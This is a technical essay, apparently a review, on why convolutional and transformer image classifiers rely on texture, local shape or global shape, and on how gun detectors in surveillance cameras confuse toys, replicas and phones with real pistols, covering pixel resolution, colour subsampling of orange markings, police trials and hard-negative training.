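Here *e* is the evidence for label *k* in patch *p*, *P* is the number of patches and *s* is the raw score. Because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter, the positions of the patches do not affect the score. Suppose a tube end contributes 30 units of evidence for "revolver" and the corner of a grip contributes 20. Together they add 50 to the sum whether they belong to one object or lie at opposite ends of a table. Extra parts also add evidence. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. Similarly, if tube ends count towards "revolver", a handful of metal pens could outscore a single barrel.

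BagNet was surprisingly accurate. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of the picture's area, its top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it reached 80.5 per cent, matching AlexNet.

Its mistakes are easy to trace, because each patch's contribution is visible. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" (an apple) because of the green edges of sliced cucumber, and a picture of a miniskirt "book jacket" because of the lettering in it. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. VGG-16 also misclassified the cleaver and the miniskirt.

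Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of a picture, but some do so very little. When Brendel and Bethge masked several parts at once, the effect on VGG-16's score was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, as long as the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis program that preserves local patterns but destroys the arrangement of the object, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent.

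BagNet shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape. Geirhos and colleagues cited it in support of their texture hypothesis, but it does not separate texture from local shape. A 33-pixel patch can contain the rim of a tube or the bend of a handle as easily as a piece of fur, and Brendel and Bethge found that most of the evidence BagNet used lay around the shapes of objects.

### Removing one cue at a time

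That separation is the aim of the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, whose title turns the original claim into its opposite. They argue that a conflict between two cues shows which is more conspicuous, not which one a network needs. A network might choose elephant skin over a cat's outline and still recognise ordinary cats by their ears. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

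$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue weakened}}{\text{accuracy on the original pictures}}$$

The test set contained 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles, which are about 75 pixels wide, disrupted global shape. A six-by-six grid, with tiles of about 37 pixels, disrupted local shape as well. A bilateral filter weakened texture by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths fine patterns but leaves strong edges in place. Converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour.

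Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, again for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy in per cent.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
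| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN. ViT, DeiT and CLIP are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and use an operation called attention to combine information from all of them.

The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape, but only a fifth when they weakened texture. They conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. But weakening texture hurt the same model slightly more than disrupting global shape did. The old and new experiments therefore agree that the outline of the whole object matters less to a standard CNN than one would expect.

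### Weighing the two experiments

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the textures included other cues. A "chair" texture made from pictures of chairs also contains pieces of chair contour and the colours of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be using local shape. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave CNNs more texture to use because they gather evidence from all over a picture. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories as silhouettes, which could have nudged them towards shape.

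In the original experiment, Geirhos and colleagues ran two checks that bear on these objections. In one, they confined the texture to the inside of a silhouette on a white background, much as Baker and colleagues did. The networks still favoured texture, but less strongly, which supports the objection about the background. In the other, they told a new group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture category. These people still chose shape much of the time, which suggests a real human preference, though silhouette icons could also have made the instruction harder to follow. The objection about leaking cues remains unanswered, and it is the most serious one for manufactured objects, since a picture of many bottles is full of bottle necks.

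The newer experiment also has weaknesses, including its choice of pictures. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Pictures classified with high confidence are likely to contain several strong cues, so a network that loses one can still rely on the others. In the paper's supplement, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet labels, average relative accuracy with texture weakened was 62 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the 16-label test. With local shape weakened, it was 24 per cent. Choosing among 1,000 labels is also harder than choosing among 16, so the selection of pictures may explain only part of the difference between the two tests.

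Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated tiles meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the tile borders from a shuffled picture onto the original. With a four-by-four grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.81 with the lines alone and 0.55 with shuffled tiles. With an eight-by-eight grid, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07. The false edges therefore explain much of the loss, but not all of it. They lowered ConvNeXtV2's score much less, to 0.91 with the eight-by-eight lines.

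The treatments also remove different amounts of each cue. The researchers found that a bilateral filter of almost the same strength left about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture, whereas shuffling a six-by-six grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. The figures of 80 and 28 per cent therefore compare the effect of losing about half of the texture with that of losing most of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of each, though it is not obvious how to equate an amount of texture with an amount of shape.

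Much of the apparent gap between people and the best CNN came from the scoring rule, which counted a network's answer as correct only if the confidence scores for the right category added up to more than 0.5. When the researchers instead took the category with the highest score, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 per cent of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75 per cent, almost the same as people. The order of the networks did not change.

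Shuffling 37-pixel tiles ruined the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, which also conflicts somewhat with the earlier scrambling results. A BagNet can classify images from 33-pixel patches in any order, and VGG-16 kept most of its accuracy on synthesised textures. The method of scrambling may explain the difference. Texture synthesis produces a continuous picture in which contours can continue, while shuffling tiles cuts every contour that crosses a border, so a tube end that straddles two tiles becomes two unrelated arcs. The networks and scoring rules also differed, so the studies do not settle the question.

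The evidence that networks rely on local shape is fairly good for manufactured objects. It comes from both Baker's filled and scrambled silhouettes and Burgert's shuffled tiles, which have different flaws. The evidence against texture is weaker, because even in the newer experiment, removing about half of the texture reduced the standard network's accuracy on easy pictures by a fifth.

### What the two accounts predict for guns

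A network that relies on local shape may label an object "gun" because it has a tube end and an angled grip, even if the rest of it looks nothing like a gun. If the network relies on texture instead, a metallic sheen may be enough. The two kinds of network would therefore probably differ on harmless objects that have only one of these cues.

| Object | Texture reliance | Local-shape reliance | Global-shape reliance |
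|---|---|---|---|
| Crinkled foil packet | Error likely | Error only if folds resemble a tube end or grip | Error unlikely |
| Polished metal flute | Error likely | Error possible, from the tube end | Error unlikely |
| Matt plastic hair dryer | Error unlikely | Error likely | Error possible |
| Brightly coloured toy pistol | Error unlikely | Error likely | Error likely |

These predictions go beyond what the experiments show. Weakening a cue shows whether a network needs it to recognise a real object, but a false positive depends on whether the cue is enough to produce the same label for a different kind of object. A network may need a cue that isn't sufficient on its own. The cue-conflict pictures are closer to false positives because they show how a misleading surface can affect the classification of an object that the network would otherwise recognise. The scrambled silhouettes also test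 sufficiency, since the parts alone were enough to keep the label.

None of these experiments examined guns as a separate category, and the 16 categories of the cue-conflict experiment include no guns. Burgert and colleagues came closest by analysing all 1,000 ImageNet labels, three of which are guns. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88 per cent of the labels, and more than colour for 94.2 per cent. But the supplement gives the results as distributions and names only a few unusual labels, none of them a gun. Recognition depended unusually little on local shape for zebra, spider's web and stone wall, unusually heavily on texture for bath towel and stingray, and unusually heavily on colour for ladle, coffeepot and chain. The gun labels probably follow the majority, but all three could easily be among the 12 per cent for which local shape did not matter more than texture.

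A gun detector's cues may also differ from those of the ImageNet network it started from. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other collections, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite photographs more on texture. Networks they fine-tuned on everyday collections, such as pets and flowers, still relied mainly on local shape. A detector fine-tuned on pistols and phones seems closer to these everyday networks, but its training pictures could change how much it relies on each cue. If every pistol in them is dark steel and every background object is pale plastic, the detector can separate the two by surface alone.

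One could test which cues a particular detector relies on by taking harmless objects it has reported as guns, weakening texture, local shape and colour in turn, and recording which change lowers the pistol score. The test would also need to account for distance, because the object fills much of the frame in most of the laboratory pictures. If a 20-centimetre object covers only 20 pixels in a corridor camera's picture, each pixel represents a centimetre. At that scale, fine grooves and surface grain disappear, and a tube end two centimetres wide shrinks to two pixels.

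### How training changes the balance

Several results so far suggest that a network's preferences come from its training, and Hermann and colleagues examined how. They first trained networks on pictures with conflicting cues, including large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Since networks can learn shape readily, something about the usual training on ImageNet must favour texture.

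Random cropping is part of the cause. Developers usually train on random crops to get more variety out of each photograph, and a crop may cover as little as 8 per cent of the picture. A small crop of a revolver may show the grain of the metal but not the outline, so texture becomes the more dependable cue. When the networks were trained on centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, and VGG-16's from 11.2 to 15.8. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell, from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent for ResNet-50.

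Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise during training also made networks rely more on shape, because these changes make surface detail less reliable while leaving the outline fairly intact. Together they raised ResNet-50's shape share to 36.1 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent, but accuracy dropped to 71.1 per cent.

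Hermann and colleagues also tested these networks on hand-drawn sketches, which contain almost no texture. Accuracy rose from 22.4 per cent with standard training to 29.8 per cent after the colour, blur and noise changes, and was 30.5 per cent for the network with the highest shape share. Nearly all of the improvement had occurred once the shape share reached 36 per cent, and increasing it further mainly lowered accuracy on photographs.

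They also froze an ordinary AlexNet and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. This classifier identified the shape in cue-conflict pictures 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, which suggests that the network's later layers lost some of the shape information. The new final layer added in fine-tuning could in principle make better use of shape than the original did, depending on the new training pictures.

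Modern training methods had a larger effect in the suppression experiment, raising a ResNet-50's relative accuracy on pictures with disrupted local shape from 28 to 62 per cent without any change in design. But some of these methods paste a rectangle from one picture into another or blank out part of a picture, which creates artificial straight edges like those in the test pictures. Burgert and colleagues mention this similarity as a limitation, so some of the gain may come from training on damaged pictures. Modern training also did not help every network, as EfficientNet, another CNN, kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy.

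### Transformers and vision-language models

The evidence is mixed on whether transformers rely more on global shape than convolutional networks do. Transformers can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer, which might favour shape. But when Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention, its shape share was 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the ordinary version. In the suppression experiment, ViT had nearly the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training.

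CLIP came closest to people under every treatment except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet did marginally better. CLIP learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language makes a network rely more on the meaning of a picture and less on low-level cues. The comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because CLIP also trained on far more pictures than most of the others. DeiT, a transformer of the same size that learned from ImageNet without captions, kept 73 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, only three points less than CLIP.

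Some newer vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of the question can shift such a model towards shape or texture with little effect on its accuracy. Neutral questions often gave results similar to those from questions that asked for shape, which suggests that the models favour shape by default. Questions that asked for texture changed the answers more. Replacing "shape" or "texture" with synonyms also worked to some degree, though less consistently for "texture", perhaps because words like "touch" and "taste" have little to do with vision. For two of the models, automatically generated questions increased the use of texture more than handwritten ones did.

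The wording of a question can therefore change which cue determines a model's answer, without retraining. But accuracy hardly changed, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that telling a model to look at shape would reduce its mistakes.

### Does more reliance on shape reduce errors?

The stylised pictures provide the best-known evidence that it does. Geirhos and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, object detection and pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. For detection, they put each network inside Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that Olmos and colleagues used to detect pistols.

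| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score (higher is better) | Damage error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on a mix of stylised and ordinary pictures improved detection and made the network better at handling damaged pictures. Training on stylised pictures alone, which produced the shape share of 81 per cent, brought neither benefit. That network's error was 89.3 under JPEG compression, against 76.8 for the network trained on ordinary pictures, and 88.8 against 74.7 when the picture was out of focus. Both kinds of damage are common in security footage. If reliance on shape had caused the improvement, the network trained only on stylised pictures should have improved too, so greater variety in the training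 pictures is a more plausible explanation.

Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings. In one, stylised pictures made networks more robust independently of any increase in their reliance on shape. In another, neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicted how well a network would handle new kinds of pictures.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to make networks rely on shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) alters the pooling step by spacing out the values that the network compares, a change called dilation. Kihara and colleagues' event-camera training emphasises contours, but it made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs.

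These studies include no count of false gun reports for either the stylised pictures or the event-camera training. The detection score above covers everyday objects such as cars and chairs, and it combines false positives and missed objects into a single number. Even a network that relied entirely on global shape would make some false reports. It should give a foil packet a low pistol score, but it could still mistake a toy pistol for a real one because the two can have the same outline.

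## Toys, phones and other objects that look like guns

A toy pistol and a phone can both cause a false report, but for different reasons. A realistic toy has the same outline as the pistol it copies, and often the same colour and finish. From across a room, a camera may record nothing that distinguishes the two, and then no amount of training would let a network tell them apart. A phone has no barrel, trigger guard or angled grip. If it covers enough pixels, the image shows these differences and the network has failed to use them.

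Showing people the same cropped image is a rough way to tell whether the error comes from the image or the model. If they cannot tell whether the object is a gun, even with plenty of time, the image probably lacks the evidence. If they immediately see that it is a phone, the fault lies with the model or its training pictures. The test is imperfect because a network may pick up differences too faint for people to notice. It still helps in choosing a remedy, such as a closer camera when people cannot identify a toy, or better training pictures when they easily recognize a phone.

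### How many pixels a toy gun covers

For an ordinary lens with a viewing angle *θ*, the width of the scene at distance *d* is

$$W = 2d\tan(\theta/2)$$

A camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 20 metres at a distance of 10 metres. If its picture is 1,920 pixels wide, each metre spans 96 pixels. Seen from the side, a 20-centimetre pistol is about 19 pixels long, and a one-centimetre detail, such as a plug in the muzzle, is about one pixel wide.

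Many detectors shrink each frame before processing it, often to a width of 640 pixels, which leaves 32 pixels per metre. The table gives the resulting sizes in pixels.

| Distance | Pistol, full frame | Plug, full frame | Pistol, shrunken frame | Plug, shrunken frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 64 | 3.2 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 5 m | 38 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 10 m | 19 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 20 m | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 |

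These are best cases, with a sharp lens, a still hand and the pistol side-on to the camera. Turning the pistol 60 degrees from side-on halves its length in the picture. Nineteen pixels are enough to show that a long part meets a short one at an angle. But the opening of a trigger guard, about 2.5 centimetres across, covers only two or three pixels in the full frame and less than one in the shrunken frame.

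Guns are often about this small in real footage too. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines 7,767 security camera pictures from three collections. The average handgun measured 47 pixels in a mock attack filmed at the University of Seville, 25 in acted scenes from Monash University, and 16 in recordings of real robberies and shootings, slightly less than the 19 pixels in the example. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) also lists small size among the main reasons guns are hard to detect in video.

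Yellapragada and colleagues also point out that a hand often hides most of a gun, leaving only the barrel visible as a thin rectangle. A phone held by one end and turned partly away from the camera also looks like a thin rectangle. At 10 metres neither shows much detail, so the phone can be as hard to identify as a replica. The kind of error a phone causes can therefore depend on its distance from the camera.

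### Orange plugs and coloured plastic

American law tries to make toy guns recognisable by their colour. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for entering into commerce of imitation firearms* requires a blaze orange plug in the barrel, set back no more than 6 millimetres from the muzzle, and allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to approve other markings. According to CPSC's *Toy, Look-Alike, and Imitation Firearms Business Guidance*, a manufacturer can choose any one of four:

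- the orange plug;
- an orange band around the outside of the barrel, covering at least the last 6 millimetres;
- a transparent or translucent body that leaves the contents clearly visible;
- a surface that is entirely or mostly white or one of seven bright colours.

The rule covers toy guns, water pistols, replicas that cannot fire and airsoft guns that shoot non-metallic pellets. It does not cover traditional BB, paintball and pellet guns, or collectors' replicas of antique firearms, so an object can look exactly like a firearm and legally have no marking.

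The two smallest markings are hard to see on camera. The plug sits inside the barrel, so it may be invisible from the side. It is visible from the front, but the pistol's long outline is foreshortened from that angle. A band of the minimum depth is visible from the side, but at 10 metres it covers only about 0.6 of a pixel in the full frame and 0.2 in the shrunken frame.

Video storage then weakens the colour. Most formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, because people notice fine detail in brightness more easily. The camera converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour-difference values. Under a common scheme called 4:2:0, it keeps every pixel's brightness value but only one pair of colour-difference values for each two-by-two block of pixels.

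Suppose an orange plug fills one pixel of a four-pixel block, with red, green and blue values of (250, 100, 0), and the other three show a dark barrel at (50, 50, 50). Red minus green is 150 on the plug and 0 on the barrel. If the camera averages the colour across the block, all four pixels have a difference of about 38. The decoded plug is a dull tan, at roughly (163, 125, 100), and the barrel turns dark brown. When the software shrinks the frame to a third of its width, it merges about nine pixels into one, and the difference drops to about 17. A warm lamp could produce an equally strong tint, and video compression may remove what is left of the plug's colour.

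A water pistol made entirely of bright green plastic loses much less colour information, because neighbouring pixels inside its outline are all green and averaging them barely changes the colour. In good light, a camera 10 metres away should record that colour clearly, so a detector that still reports a gun has failed to use it. This error is more like mistaking a phone for a gun than mistaking a black replica for one.

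### How police officers responded to the markings

The best evidence on whether the markings work comes from an experiment on people, commissioned by the US National Institute of Justice. Carlson and Finn (1989), in *Test of the Visibility of Toy and Replica Handgun Markings*, sent police officers through simulated confrontations at an FBI training site. A man walked out of an alley 15 or 30 feet away (about 4.6 or 9.1 metres), turned towards the officer and aimed a pistol, all within about two seconds. Officers could not take cover. Each had a deactivated revolver and was told to fire it if they felt their life was in danger. The analysis covered 86 officers and 687 confrontations.

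| Pistol | Confrontations | Officer fired |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked replica | 284 | 98% |
| Replica with orange plug | 201 | 96% |
| Water pistol with orange band | 52 | 77% |
| White water pistol | 49 | 59% |
| Orange and purple water pistol | 50 | 56% |
| Transparent green water pistol | 51 | 33% |

The plug made almost no difference. The transparent pistol did best, but the officers still fired at it in 45 per cent of confrontations at 30 feet and 15 per cent at 15 feet.

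The comparison between markings is not entirely fair, because the plugs were in accurate replicas while the other markings were on plastic water pistols. Firearms instructors could tell the replicas from real pistols only by close inspection. The transparent water pistol was also a copy of a different type of gun. Firing doesn't necessarily mean that an officer mistook a toy for a real gun, either. About 40 per cent of the officers fired at every pistol they saw, and some explained afterwards that they were watching the man's behaviour, because he had ignored their orders.

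The officers had a sharper view than the camera in the example. From 30 feet, a one-centimetre plug spans nearly 4 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). A normal eye can resolve detail of about one minute, but a single pixel of that camera covers about 3.6 minutes at the centre of the picture. The detector does have some advantages. Fear doesn't affect it, and it can examine many frames, although extra frames help only if some of them record the marking.

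### What detectors have learned about replicas

Direct tests on detectors seem to be scarce. A quick search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none that tests a detector on both real guns and toy or replica guns and compares the scores, though such a test may have appeared elsewhere. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) lists a related difficulty, background objects with gun-like structures, as one of the major problems in weapon detection, and warns that false reports cause public panic and mistrust. The paper gives no error rate for toys.

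Qi, Tan and colleagues gathered more than 51,000 pictures of guns for *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021). Many came from the Internet Movie Firearms Database, a website that catalogues guns in films. Film crews often use replicas and guns that fire only blanks, so many of the objects labelled "gun" probably could not fire a bullet. In their tests on film clips, Olmos and colleagues counted a pistol as present when the human eye could recognise one. A detector developed this way learns to report objects that look like guns, including good replicas.

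### Why phones need their own training pictures

When a phone is near the camera, its pixels differ from those of a pistol, so a model can in principle be trained to tell them apart. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues warn that phones, keys and wallets may be an important source of false positives in real use. The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are images that contain no gun but in which a model is likely to detect one.

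The training formula explains why these pictures are so useful. Let *p* be the pistol score that a two-label classifier gives to a picture with no gun in it, and let *s* be the lead of the raw score for "pistol" over the raw score for "background". The penalty and its slope are

$$L = -\ln(1-p) \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = p$$

During training, a picture without a pistol pushes the classifier's weights towards a lower pistol score, and the push is stronger when the picture's current score is higher. A blank wall with a score of 0.01 gives a push of 0.01, while a phone with a score of 0.9 gives a push of 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. Once the classifier has learned that walls and dogs aren't pistols, it learns very little from more pictures of them. If the collection contains no phones in hands, nothing in training directly corrects the high score that they receive.

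### The training sets of 2017

Olmos and colleagues built up their training pictures in stages and compared the resulting classifiers on the same 608 test pictures, half of which showed a pistol. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how hard it is to measure the benefit of hard negatives. The precision and recall below are calculated from the published counts.

| Training set | Labels | Gun pictures | Other pictures | False positives | Pistols found | Precision | Recall |
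|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,990 | 5,110 | 191 | 32 | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 751 | 1,056 | 11 | 98 | 89.9% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 28 | 751 | 4,716 | 5 | 85 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 102 | 200 | 9,061 | 6 | 97 | 94.2% | 31.9% |

For the first training set, the paper prints a precision of 22.70 per cent and a recall of 14.35 per cent. The counts give a precision of 14.35 per cent (32/223) and a recall of 10.53 per cent (32/304), which the paper prints one column too far to the right. The gun-free pictures in that row also add up to 300 instead of 304.

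The corrected figures are strange because the first classifier reported a gun in 64 per cent of the pictures without one, but in only 11 per cent of the pictures with a pistol. Even a classifier that had learned nothing would report guns equally often in both halves of the test set, so the variety of weapons in the class, which Olmos and colleagues blamed, cannot be the whole explanation. The much worse result suggests that a misleading cue, perhaps the background, was more common in the gun-free pictures, or that the table contains another mistake. In either case, the figure of 191 false positives is an unreliable starting point.

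The drop from 191 to 11 may also be due mostly to the pictures of hands holding phones and pens, or mostly to narrowing the class to pistols. The researchers made both changes at the same step, and the collection shrank to about a fifth its former size. To isolate the effect of those pictures, they would have needed another classifier trained on the same pistols but with ordinary background pictures, and they don't report one.

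The later improvements, from 11 false positives to 5 or 6, amount to only five or six pictures out of 304 and could be chance. The classifier with 28 labels also found 13 fewer pistols, so it may have had fewer false positives only because it reported pistols less often. The classifier with 102 labels is slightly better evidence that variety helps, because it had five fewer false positives and missed only one more pistol.

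Each of the four classifiers found fewer than a third of the pistols, and a model that rarely labels anything a pistol will produce few false positives. The team's Faster R-CNN detector, which produced 57 false positives, was trained without a separate set of pictures of phones and pens in people's hands. Every training picture contained a pistol, and everything else in the picture served as background. That may have contributed to the detector's errors, though the type of model was also different.

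### Six objects that people hold alike

The 2017 detector confused pistols with knives, phones, banknotes, purses and cards, according to *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning* (2020), by Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers. They concluded that the detector had learned the way people hold a pistol as a key feature of the pistol. To correct this, they made a more suitable set of pictures, giving each of the five other objects its own label and photographing all of them in similar grips.

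The researchers built the training set in four steps and tested an ordinary six-label classifier after each one. With the first collection, which came mostly from the internet, the classifier's average recall across the six labels was 77.4 per cent. It rose to 82.7 per cent when they added photographs from a good camera, and to 89.4 per cent when they added images from two security cameras. Finally, they removed blurred pictures and any in which a person could not recognise the object, and recall reached 91.0 per cent. The final training set had 5,680 pictures.

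They also replaced the single classifier with 15 smaller decisions, one for each pair of objects:

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} = \frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 15$$

In pairwise voting, one network decides only between pistol and phone, another only between pistol and purse, and so on, and a voting rule combines their answers. This has some appeal because a closed hand appears with both pistols and phones, so a network has to use other features to reduce its error in telling them apart. With the final pictures, however, pairwise voting raised average recall only from 91.0 to about 93 per cent. Better pictures had already raised it by nearly 14 points, although some of that gain may come from training and test pictures having similar sources.

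The results for one of the voting rules show which objects the system still mistook for weapons.

| Actual object | Crops tested | Labelled pistol | Labelled knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| Purse | 104 | 4 | 2 |
| Phone | 115 | 1 | 4 |
| Card | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| All four | 406 | 8 | 6 |

The system labelled only 2 per cent of the harmless objects "pistol". It mistook a phone for a pistol once and for a purse ten times. This is good evidence that a network can tell these objects apart when the crop is clear and the training set includes them. But Pérez-Hernández and colleagues note that the pistol and knife pictures were more numerous and of higher quality than the others, which may have made the weapons easier to recognise.

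Video was harder to classify. The researchers filmed people with the six objects in a small office and an entrance hall, then used Faster R-CNN to find regions and the pairwise networks to relabel them. When the detector passed on every region with a score above 0.1, its labels were wrong 2,546 times across the four videos. One of the best voting rules reduced these errors to 1,413. With a threshold of 0.9, errors fell only from 676 to 598, and in one video they rose from 133 to 155.

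These totals count every wrong label equally, whether a purse is labelled "card" or a phone is labelled "pistol". The paper gives no separate figure for false guns in the videos. The pairwise step also can only relabel a region, not discard it. In the first video, at the lower threshold, the detector produced 1,189 correct reports and 630 wrong ones, while the new system produced 1,525 and 294. Both totals are 1,819, because relabelling turned wrong reports into correct ones without removing any. If someone had carried a crisp packet through the hall, the system would have had to choose among the same six labels for it.

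The researchers' accounts of the method's speed also conflict. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues measured about 6 frames per second with the pairwise networks and 8 without them, and called this near real time. A year later, in *MULTICAST*, Olmos and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the earlier study, wrote that the method needed too much computation to run in real time.

### Larger collections of harmless pictures

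A list of five objects cannot cover everything that people carry. Qi and colleagues collected a broader set of 94,000 pictures without guns from ImageNet and COCO, another large collection of everyday photographs. The published version of their dataset contains considerably more. They also ran their system on cameras in a private office and added the objects that it mistook for guns. This is a practical way to find hard negatives because developers do not have to guess which objects will cause trouble. However, cameras in an office may miss objects found in other places, such as a school band room.

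Qi and colleagues trained three classifiers of increasing depth to check the crops that the detector had reported, and tested them on 998 pictures of guns and 980 of other things. The deepest, ResNet-50, had a precision of 95.99 per cent and a recall of 99.69 per cent, which means it labelled about 40 of the 980 harmless pictures as guns and missed about three real guns. ResNet-18, the smallest, labelled roughly 46 harmless pictures as guns and missed about 14 real ones, so the extra depth reduced missed guns much more than false positives. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to some very hard cases and say the problem is "still to be solved".

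The classifier also resizes every crop to 112 by 112 pixels. Enlarging a pistol that covered 19 pixels in the original frame only fills in values between the recorded ones, so it cannot reveal a trigger guard or an orange plug that the camera did not resolve.

Yellapragada and colleagues tested five newer detectors on pictures that contain both people and objects easily confused with handguns. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. On the Monash pictures, the detectors scored between 86.8 and 91.7. On the 29 pictures with similar objects, such as phones, they scored 17 to 20 points lower. In the Seville collection, however, three of the five scored slightly higher on the 109 pictures with similar objects than on the whole test set, and only one scored much lower.

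All five detectors scored lower on the Monash pictures, but 29 pictures are very few, and pictures with phones may also differ in other ways, such as distance or lighting. Average precision also falls when a detector misses real guns, so the lower scores do not prove that the detectors mistook phones for guns. The Seville detectors scored only 36.5 to 48.9 on the whole test set, which left less room for similar objects to lower the scores further.

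### When a toy gun counts as a false positive

All these error counts depend on what the developers decided to call a gun. In the Seville pictures, Yellapragada and colleagues looked only for handguns and treated shotguns as background, so reporting a shotgun as a handgun counts as a false positive, though a security guard would hardly call it a false alarm. Similarly, an alert triggered by a realistic toy is false if it means "there is a firearm here", but correct if it means "someone is holding what looks like a gun, please check".

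Whether a test counts realistic replicas as guns can greatly change a system's measured precision. Suppose a system sends 20 alerts, of which 4 show real guns, 6 realistic replicas and 10 phones and umbrellas. Its precision is 4/20, or 20 per cent, if replicas count as errors, and 10/20, or 50 per cent, if they count as guns. Neither figure is very informative unless the developer explains how the test treated replicas.

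It makes sense for a shop's robbery alarm to treat a convincing replica as a gun, because robbers use replicas too. NCJRS's *Toy Guns* (1990), a survey of American police departments, found that 458 departments knew of 5,654 robberies committed with imitation guns between January 1985 and September 1989. A police spokesman in Tempe, Arizona, told Tucson Weekly that officers there learn to de-escalate any situation with an apparent firearm, not to tell fake guns from real ones.

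A school has more reason to worry about the opposite mistake. The same survey recorded 252 cases in which officers used force because they believed an imitation gun was real. An alert about a pupil with a toy could bring armed police into a building where nobody is in danger, and the officers would arrive expecting a gun. The consequences for the child could be terrible even if the system worked as its developers intended.

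It might seem safest to put replicas into the background class, so that the detector learns to ignore them. That works only if the image contains a difference to learn. Suppose that real pistols and replicas produce identical crops at a certain distance, and that a share *q* of those crops in the training set are real. The network must give all of them the same score *p*, and its average penalty is

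$$L = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This function is lowest when *p* = *q*, where its slope is zero. If 70 per cent of the crops show real pistols, the score that minimises it is 0.7 for every crop, whether the pistol is real or a replica. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would report neither the replicas nor the real pistols.

Developers can label brightly coloured toys as background with much less risk of missing real guns, because the toys' colour can still be visible in the image. For a black replica 10 metres away, "apparent gun" would be a more accurate label. A person who can look at a closer camera, or who knows that the drama club is rehearsing, can then decide whether the gun is real.

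## Hands, posture and background

Context helps people judge an ambiguous picture. It also affects a detector's score, because the final layers receive features of the hand, arm and wall behind them along with those of the object.

### How the surroundings reach the final layers

Every layer widens the patch of the picture on which a value in a feature map depends. If *r* is the width of the patch in pixels, *k* the width of the filter and *j* the distance in pixels between neighbouring values in the map, then

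$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j$$
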